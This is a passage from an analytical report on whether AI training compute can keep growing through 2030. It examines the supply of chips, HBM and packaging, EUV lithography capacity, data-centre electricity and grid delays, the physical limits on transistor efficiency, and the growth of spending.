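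Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, for example, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while spending on R&D compute rose. OpenAI had found more to gain from post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text, and competition left it little time to scale that stage up. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training. If that is right, the change in allocation let OpenAI improve its models for one generation without a larger training run, but only postponed the need for more compute.

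## Can factories make enough chips, memory and packaging?

Better software and scheduling might double the useful work a cluster does, but only once. After that, growth in computing power has to come from more and better chips, and the factories that make them take years to build.

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across. Lithography machines project patterns of light onto it, and other machines turn the patterns into transistors and wires. For the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic wafers, which carry the arithmetic circuits, and cuts them into dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack consists of several thin dies of DRAM, the kind of memory that PCs, phones and ordinary servers also use.

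TSMC then packages the parts with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

### Why the scarcest part sets output

The number of finished chips is the least of three numbers:

- logic dies / logic dies per chip
- HBM stacks / stacks per chip
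- packaging wafers × packages per wafer

A chip like Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If in one month factories made 2.4 million logic dies, 7.2 million HBM stacks and 90,000 packaging wafers with room for 12 chips each, there would be enough logic for 1.2 million chips, enough packaging for 1.08 million and enough memory for 900,000. Memory would therefore limit output to 900,000 chips. More packaging alone would not raise output, and a third more memory would raise it by only a fifth, because packaging would then become the limit.

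Once a design is finished, extra supply of one part therefore can't make up for a shortage of another. Designers can change the proportions in the next generation, as Google did when it chose slower memory for TPU 8t, but recent designs have mostly used more memory per chip. If a new chip needed 12 stacks instead of eight, the same 7.2 million stacks would supply only 600,000 chips.

### From packaging to memory

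Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each part goes into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited chip production, and the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest part during 2025.

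| Part | Share used by the four designers | Most they could gain by outbidding everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% after the 2025 expansion | About 1.2x |
| HBM | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 | Almost nothing |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | About 9x |

The last column shows why logic was a less strict limit. Phones, PCs and networking chips use the same advanced wafers, so an AI company that needed more could outbid phone makers for them. Hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so there were few other buyers to outbid.

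The four companies' share of HBM rose partly because the market lost Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed that market. The US designers soon bought the memory this freed up, because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each.

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. At that share, a 50% rise in the price of HBM makes a chip's components about a third more expensive.

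### HBM takes wafers from ordinary memory

Memory makers can quickly produce more HBM by converting lines that make ordinary DRAM, but a unit of HBM needs more than three times as much wafer area and packaging capacity as ordinary memory, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM will make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Some forecasters expect its share to reach almost 40% by 2029.

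Suppose the 20% and 30% figures are HBM's share of DRAM wafers, and that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds three times as much data as a wafer of HBM. Moving from 20% to 30% then raises HBM output by half, cuts ordinary DRAM output by an eighth, and lowers total output in bits by about 8%. If HBM output had to grow 2.5x a year only by converting ordinary DRAM wafers, HBM would take up every DRAM wafer in the world in less than two years.

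AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so conversion eventually hurts AI companies too. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Taking all the rest would give them only about 1.4 times as much memory. OpenAI alone reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of global output.

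Other buyers have already paid for much of the shift. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will be five times as high at the end of 2026 as in 2024. According to HK01, the research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM and flash rose 10–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026. HK01 also reports that PC shipments fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter.

### How long will the shortage last?

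Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. SK Hynix says demand will exceed supply until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. HK01 reports that customers have booked all of its capacity through 2029, but Ganglani's lower figure comes from the company's earnings presentation.

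Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has said production will lag demand by 20% until at least 2030. According to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung avverte* (2026), Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue through 2028, and has already sold all the HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, it will make in 2027.

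These companies all gain from forecasts of a shortage, because buyers who fear one sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $62 billion, about 80% of its revenue. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* points out that suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage.

Buyers have given similar warnings, which makes the shortage itself hard to doubt. Michael Dell, whose company buys memory for its servers, expects supplies of DRAM and HBM to get worse in 2027 and thinks some parts could stay scarce for up to four years. Gerke also reports in *Dell warnt vor verschärfter Speicherkrise* that Dell has about $95 billion of orders for AI servers that it can't fill promptly. But the company also sells servers, and a warning may persuade its customers to order sooner.

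SK Hynix's spending suggests less certainty than its forecast does. It plans to invest at least $30 billion in capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is about half of what it earned in one quarter. A shortage of equipment and factory space may explain some of the caution, but memory makers also remember earlier busts. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, says that everybody in this cyclical industry is "very concerned about overcapacity".

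A shortage can quickly turn into a glut because factories ordered during a boom all open at about the same time. Suppose production is 20% below demand and grows 25% a year. If demand stops growing, production catches up in one year and exceeds demand by 25% a year later. Some of the demand may also be temporary. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding, and buyers who hoard will order less once they stop worrying about supply.

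Forecasters disagree about when a memory glut might arrive. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that investors worry about oversupply by 2028, while experts quoted in the South Korean press expect a flood of new memory in 2029. By late October, SK Hynix's share price had fallen to half its mid-year peak despite record profits. Howell (2026) also raises the possibility of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

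A glut would help AI developers at first by making memory cheaper. But it would also discourage memory makers from building new factories, so a bust in 2028 or 2029 could cause another shortage a few years later.

### Packaging and logic tighten again

Memory is no longer the only scarce part. TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its packaging were in short supply in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

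*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) gives industry estimates that TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for 2027. Either would roughly double the 2026 level.

Even this may not be enough. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES forecasts demand for 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. If TSMC's monthly capacity rises evenly from 106,000 to 227,000 wafers over the year, it will average about 167,000, below the forecast demand.

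Other companies can meet some of the excess demand for packaging. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to do similar work on 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, mostly for server processors. Intel has a competing method, which Amazon plans to use for some of its Trainium 3 chips from early 2027. These alternatives make packaging easier to expand than HBM production, which only three companies do.

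Testing could also slow output. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Nvidia's Rubin chips may take up to seven times as long.

Logic will become a more serious limit too, because Rubin moves Nvidia to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where it competes with phone makers for capacity. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). Its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, although it will now put most of the growth into advanced processes.

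### How long it takes to expand

Packaging lines are the quickest to add. Their equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, up from three to six months.

Whole factories take much longer. CIGI says building and equipping one takes at least two years, while HK01 puts the time from breaking ground to mass production at three to five years. SK Hynix's large new sites won't produce in volume before 2028 or 2029, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) mentions a $13 billion plant that will open in 2030. Dell expects some memory factories now under construction to reach full output in 2029 or 2030.

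TSMC is building factories faster than it ever has. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reproduces TSMC's October 2026 investor call, in which the company announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan that will start mass production in the first half of 2028. Other 3-nanometre factories will start in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC also plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, and it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which is quicker than building new factories.

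All these factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs about $200 million. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) lists 44 standard EUV machines shipped in 2025, about 65 planned for 2026, and capacity for about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML expects demand to exceed that capacity in both years.

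ASML may add about a dozen more machines in 2028, but the first phase of its new plant in Eindhoven won't open until 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). An investor quoted there, who holds ASML shares, calls the company "the bottleneck". TSMC, which buys the machines, said in July that it didn't expect equipment to hold back its plans, but by October it described the supply as tight.

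Output depends mainly on how fast the total number of EUV machines grows. ASML had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025. If nearly all are still running, planned shipments would raise the total to about 365 in 2026, 450 in 2027 and 560 in 2028, or by about 23% a year. The newest model is also 13% faster, and ASML sells upgrades for older machines. But newer manufacturing processes often need more EUV exposures per wafer, and memory makers compete with TSMC for the same machines. Growth of about 25% a year in EUV-made wafers therefore seems a reasonable guess.

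Almost all output in 2027 and 2028 will come from factories and machines that companies have already planned. A decision in late 2026 to build much more would mainly affect output in 2029 and 2030.

### Transistors shrink more slowly

For decades, chipmakers got more from each wafer by fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. That growth has slowed. TSMC reports that, for a chip with a typical mix of circuits, density rises about 1.3x from its 5-nanometre process to the improved 3-nanometre one, 1.15x from there to 2 nanometres, and about 1.2x from 2 nanometres to A14, the process it plans to introduce in 2028. The total gain between 2020 and 2028 is about 1.8x, compared with 16x if density had doubled every two years.

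On-chip memory (SRAM) has improved least. One bit takes up the same area on TSMC's improved 3-nanometre process as on its 5-nanometre one, and only the 2-nanometre process reduced it modestly. Designers who want more on-chip memory therefore have to give up arithmetic circuits or use more silicon, which keeps AI chips dependent on HBM.

Progress has also required more research. In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had grown about 7% a year to keep the pace of improvement constant. Their data ended in the mid-2010s, before most of the slowdown in TSMC's figures.

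Companies have responded by putting more silicon into each chip, as Google did with Ironwood and Nvidia with Blackwell. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing packages nine and 14 times that area. The printable area is about 860 square millimetres, so a round wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size, and fewer in practice because of its edges. At most five packages would fit at 14 times the printable area. Doubling the number of packaging wafers therefore less than doubles the number of chips if the chips keep getting bigger.

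### How much output by 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how many chips a developer could use for one training run by 2030. It assumed that factories made 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, that this would grow 5–20% a year, and that about a fifth of the wafers would go to data-centre GPUs. It also assumed that one developer would own 10–40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC used every advanced wafer for GPUs, the computing power would be about ten times higher.

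Packaging has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Epoch cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026 and projected that chip output would grow 30–100% a year. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled each year, from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to more than 106,000 in 2026.

The table expresses the range of 20 million to 400 million as growth in chip sales. Companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 12 million of them that year. The table assumes one developer uses 20% of all chips sold for a single run, near the middle of Epoch AI's assumptions.

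| Yearly growth in sales, 2026 to 2030 | Total sold by the end of 2030 | Chips for one run | Place in Epoch AI's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 100 million | 20 million | Low end |
| 1.8x | 500 million | 100 million | Median |
| 2.5x | 1,950 million | 390 million | High end |

The current pace of 2.5x a year would therefore lead to the top of the range. That pace looks difficult to sustain, even for logic, where AI companies have the most room to outbid others. If the supply of advanced wafers grows 25% a year and the share used for AI chips rises from 11% to 60%, AI gets 17 times as many wafers after five years. A 1.8x gain in density raises that to about 30x, or 2.0x a year, while growth of 2.5x a year requires 98x. Faster clocks and better designs would have to supply the rest, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that design alone had seldom contributed much.

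TSMC's own forecast is roughly similar. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports that the company expects demand for AI chips to grow 55% to 60% a year until 2029, and that management thinks this is probably too low. If chips also deliver 1.4x as much arithmetic per dollar each year, as Nvidia's have, computing power would grow about 2.2x a year.

Memory allows less growth. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rises from 20% to 40% of DRAM production between 2026 and 2029 while total production grows 25% a year, HBM output grows about 1.6x a year. Denser memory would add to this. Designers could also give each unit of arithmetic less memory, but that would make chips worse at serving agents with long contexts.

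Sales therefore seem more likely to grow 1.6x to 2.0x a year than 2.5x, and Epoch AI's median is near the middle of that range. On the assumptions in the table, the largest run at the end of 2030 would then use 6 × 10²⁹ to 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if a developer can power and pay for a fifth of the world's AI chips. The compute used in the largest run would have grown 3.7x to 4.3x a year since Grok 4, compared with 5x a year since 2020.

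## Can energy supply and energy efficiency keep up?

The chips that factories make over the next few years will need electricity. How much depends on performance per watt, the computing power obtained from each unit of electrical power:

growth in power = growth in computing power / growth in performance per watt

Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year. Epoch AI found that the performance per watt of GPUs used for AI training rose about 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. At those rates, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's chips would grow about 1.95x a year, or 14.5-fold in four years.

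Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment alone at Colossus 2 has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts (MW). If the power demand of the largest site grew 1.95x a year from there, it would reach about 18 gigawatts (GW) by late 2030, or nearly 4% of average US electricity generation in 2023.

Other estimates of efficiency gains are lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the leading GPUs and TPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew 1.62x a year and their power 1.05x, which implies that speed per watt grew about 1.55x a year.

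| Chips covered | Gain in performance per watt, per year | Growth in power needed, per year | Largest site in late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs used for AI training, 2010 to 2024 | 1.28x | 1.95x | 18 GW |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | 1.40x | 1.79x | 13 GW |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, mid-2000s to 2025 | 1.55x | 1.61x | 8 GW |

Data on whole sites support the middle row. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI energy use* finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing power per watt has grown about 1.43x a year. But the record has grown faster than chip sales. If the largest site kept doubling its power every ten months, it would need about 35 GW by late 2030.

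These site figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that researchers infer IT power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, or multiply the number of chips by the power each server draws. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That ranking, from early November, listed Colossus 2 at only 946 MW and put Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 MW.

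### What companies have built since 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030, starting from Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 MW for the cluster. The trend at the time pointed to a run 5,000 times larger by 2030. Epoch AI expected chips to be 4x as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to save another 2x, and runs to last 3x as long. Together, these changes would reduce the increase in power from 5,000x to about 200x, so the run would need roughly 6 GW.

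Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one campus could supply 1 to 5 GW for a training run, and several sites together 2 to 45 GW. For its central multi-site estimate, it assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A leading company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs before chips, data or latency did.

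Construction has outpaced the central estimate. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A large share of it is in the US, so the US will probably pass Epoch AI's figure for 2030 several years early. Epoch AI estimated the 30 GW from chip sales, multiplying the power of the chips by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. If the total includes chips still awaiting installation, the capacity in use was lower.

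A count of actual sites gives a similar result. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead, though they typically use only 60–80% of their capacity. In September 2026, the 86 sites then in the dataset held about 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the tracked share is still a little under half, the world's AI data centres now have more than 40 GW, including overhead.

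The largest planned single site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is growth of about 1.5x a year from Colossus 2, well short of 1.95x. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so a site larger than Fairwater could still open in 2029 or 2030, but hardly any unannounced site could open before mid-2028.

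More efficient chips could make up most of the difference. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts each. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, planned for 2028, would have 1,632 MW for 3.7 million, or about 440 watts each. If Fairwater matched Hyperion's efficiency, it would hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, and computing power at the largest site would grow about 2.3x a year until then. That is close to 2.5x, but the calculation assumes one unusually large jump in efficiency, and both site estimates could be off by the usual factor of 1.4.

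### Waiting for the grid

Power lines and power stations often take longer to build than data centres. The table uses Epoch AI's US figures from 2024, except in the last row.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Building a transmission line | About 10 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | Five years on average |
| Building a power station of more than 3 GW | About five years |
| Receiving a large transformer | Up to two years |
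| Building a gas or solar plant | Under two years |
| Building a gigawatt-scale AI site | About two years |

A developer that relies on a new transmission line might own finished buildings and chips for years before it can switch them on. Many developers have instead built their own power plants, usually fuelled by natural gas, because of a shortage of grid connections (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). xAI brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days this way.

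On-site gas plants can pollute the air nearby. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked nearby after xAI installed them. Gas plants also need fuel, and in 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that building pipelines could be an obstacle and that renewable energy might be more practical.

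Buying power directly from an existing plant can cause disputes about who pays for the grid. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses how concentrated that demand is. Local effects can therefore be large. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

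Some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Ostrovsky notes that Texas also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts when setting prices, and its prices rose only in line with the national average. Forecasts can easily run too high because a developer that hasn't settled on a location can apply to several utilities, and an operator that counts every application will plan for data centres that nobody builds.

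More demand can also lower prices if the local grid has spare capacity, because the utility spreads the cost of its lines over more sales. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Whether residents gain or lose depends mostly on how much new equipment the data centre requires and who pays for it.

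### Do power or chips run out first?

Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered electricity a "solved problem". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the US, where Goldman Sachs had warned that a weak grid could choke the AI industry's growth.

China's experience also shows that plentiful, cheap electricity can't make up for a lack of the best chips, which US export controls keep out of the country. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that runs on the company's own Ascend chips and has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

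Epoch AI's researchers have become more optimistic about US power since 2024, and argued in a December 2025 newsletter that it is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky expects supply will probably keep up. US power generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s, so the lack of recent growth is weak evidence that the country can't build more capacity. From 2000 to 2010, it added 250 GW of gas plants. Electricity also costs little compared with chips, so AI companies can afford to pay extra for it.

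Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it sits idle the rest of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could free 76 GW for their own use by partly shutting down at peak times, which would cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. When computing power grows 2.5x a year, 0.25% is roughly one day's growth, so the lost computation matters little. The difficulty is technical, because large training runs need steady power.

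If chip sales grow 1.6x to 2.0x a year, as forecast, and one developer uses a fifth of the chips sold, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 65 to 155 million H100-equivalents. Most of these chips would be newer than Hyperion's, so suppose they average 300 watts per H100-equivalent at the slower growth rate and 250 at the faster one. The run would then need 20 to 39 GW of IT power, or about 25 to 50 GW with cooling.

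Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If a leading company could put 26% of that into one run, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it would have 26 GW, which is enough for the bottom of the range but not the top. Power therefore looks slightly scarcer than chips for a single run, though a developer could close some of the gap by using sites abroad. No site on Epoch AI's list comes near 26 GW, so such a run would have to span several.

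If growth returned to 2.5x, chips sold by the end of 2030 would total about 1,950 million H100-equivalents. Even if each averaged only 220 watts, together they would need roughly 550 GW including cooling, more than the 477 GW that all US power plants produced on average in 2023.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while global electricity demand rose 3%. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, or grow about 1.25x a year. With efficiency improving 1.4x a year, that would allow computing power to grow about 1.7x a year. This is within the range that chip factories seem able to supply, but it would be a sharp slowdown from recent years, when the power data centres require roughly doubled each year, according to Ostrovsky.

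### Where efficiency gains come from

Power has become scarce enough to change what chip designers aim for. Jouppi and colleagues write that performance per watt now matters more to them than performance per dollar, because companies struggle to find electricity for new data centres.

The peak performance per watt of Google's training chips rose 29-fold from TPU v2 in 2017 to Ironwood, or about 1.53x a year. A factor of two comes from lower precision, because Ironwood is measured in 8 bits and TPU v2 in 16. With both measured in 16 bits, the gain is about 15x, or 1.40x a year, the same rate as for leading chips in general.

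TPU energy efficiency has improved unevenly. TPU v4 was 2.7 times as efficient as TPU v3, but TPU v5p improved on v4 by only 6%. Ironwood was then 5.6 times as efficient as v5p, or 2.8 times at 16-bit precision. Extrapolating from 2023 alone would have wrongly suggested that efficiency had stalled.

Peak figures probably overstate the practical gain. Google estimates that carbon emissions from the electricity each operation uses in practice fell only about 3.7x from TPU v5p to Ironwood, compared with the 5.6x gain in peak performance per watt. The smaller number is the better guide for forecasting how much power a data centre needs.

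Gains from shorter number formats can't continue for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law" (a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, named after Nvidia's chief executive) because it compares older 16-bit speeds with newer 4-bit ones. They estimate that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and find it implausible that formats could keep getting shorter in this way. Going from 16 bits to 4 typically makes a chip four times as fast. That speedup equals about four years of progress at 1.4x a year, and developers have already used part of it.

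Savings on overhead are limited too. Cooling and other support equipment use about a quarter of the power at the sites Epoch AI tracks. Eliminating this overhead entirely would provide 1.3x as much power for computing, which is less than one year's usual gain in efficiency.

### How efficient can transistors become?

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

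*E* = *k*·*T*·ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. A bit can be 0 or 1 before it is erased but has only one value afterwards. Heat must carry away the disorder that the chip loses. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 at peak speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

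Real chips can't get close to that minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a more practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic and counted the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them.

The switching energy is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. A transistor needs more than Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, so Ho and colleagues allowed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

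The energy for the wires is

*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

where *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it holds per volt), *L* the average length of a wire, *N* the number of wires charged per operation and *V* the voltage. Voltage matters most because it enters squared. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut this energy about 12-fold, but transistors leak more current at very low voltages.

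Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for switching and about the same for wires. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges, and their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

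One standard deviation is a factor of five, which puts the efficiency limit between about 41 and 1,040 times the H100's efficiency. The median estimate also depends on transistors and wires improving well beyond what the industry expects. The 2022 edition of the main industry roadmap predicted that by 2037 transistors would shrink only slightly, voltage would fall to 0.6 volts and wire capacitance would not improve. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives a limit of only about 11 times the H100's efficiency.

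The table shows when efficiency would reach each limit if it kept improving at a steady rate from the H100's launch in 2022.

| Limit, relative to the H100 | Year reached at 1.28x a year | Year reached at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11x (roadmap values for 2037) | 2032 | 2029 |
| 41x (one standard deviation below the central estimate) | 2037 | 2033 |
| 207x (central estimate) | 2044 | 2038 |
| 1,040x (one standard deviation above) | 2050 | 2043 |

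The lowest limit would start to matter this decade. Epoch AI's figures for Hyperion already imply about three times as much computing power per watt as in the H100 clusters of 2024. But the roadmap is a forecast by engineers, so designers may well beat it. The central estimate leaves at least another decade of gains at current rates. After that, electricity supply would have to grow as fast as computing power.

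New technology could avoid some of these limits. Ho and colleagues excluded optical links, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. They also excluded reversible computing, which recovers most of the charge in each circuit instead of turning it into heat, and so isn't bound by Landauer's minimum. It would require substantially redesigning how chips work, and they call it very challenging to build with present transistors.

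### The energy cost of moving data

The 207x estimate leaves out most of the cost of fetching data, because Ho and colleagues considered mainly the wires inside the arithmetic units. Their paper lists typical energy costs for current chips:

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | About 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | About 5 picojoules |
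| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 picojoules |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), as much energy as 530 arithmetic operations. Chips therefore save energy by doing many operations with each number they fetch. Reads use about four times as much energy as arithmetic at TPU v2's 130 operations per number read, and about the same amount at Ironwood's 630. The falling ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed hurts performance on some jobs, but it also helped to raise peak performance per watt.

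When the 70-billion-weight model generates text for one user, by contrast, reading its weights takes about 2.8 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules. Serving 300 users together shares each read of the weights among them, so reading takes less energy per token than the arithmetic.

Agents with long contexts can't share all of this energy use. Each conversation in the earlier example has its own 23 GB cache, and reading it takes about 0.9 joules per token, more than 40 times the energy of the arithmetic. More efficient arithmetic would hardly reduce that. The capacitance of a wire depends little on the size of the transistors at its ends, and it has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Moving memory closer to the processor or shrinking the caches would save more energy for these workloads than better transistors would.

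## How long can spending keep growing, and what do forecasts of computing power say?

Companies pay for chips, buildings and power plants long before these earn anything. How much computing power the money buys depends on price-performance, so

growth in spending = growth in computing power / growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The long-run average is lower, about 30% a year.

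| Growth in computing power, per year | Spending growth needed if price-performance rises 1.3x | Spending growth needed if it rises 1.49x |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0x (the upper end of what chip factories seem able to supply) | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 2.5x (chip sales since 2024) | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 4x (OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025) | 3.1x | 2.7x |
| 5x (the largest training runs) | 3.8x | 3.4x |

The last row fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5x a year.

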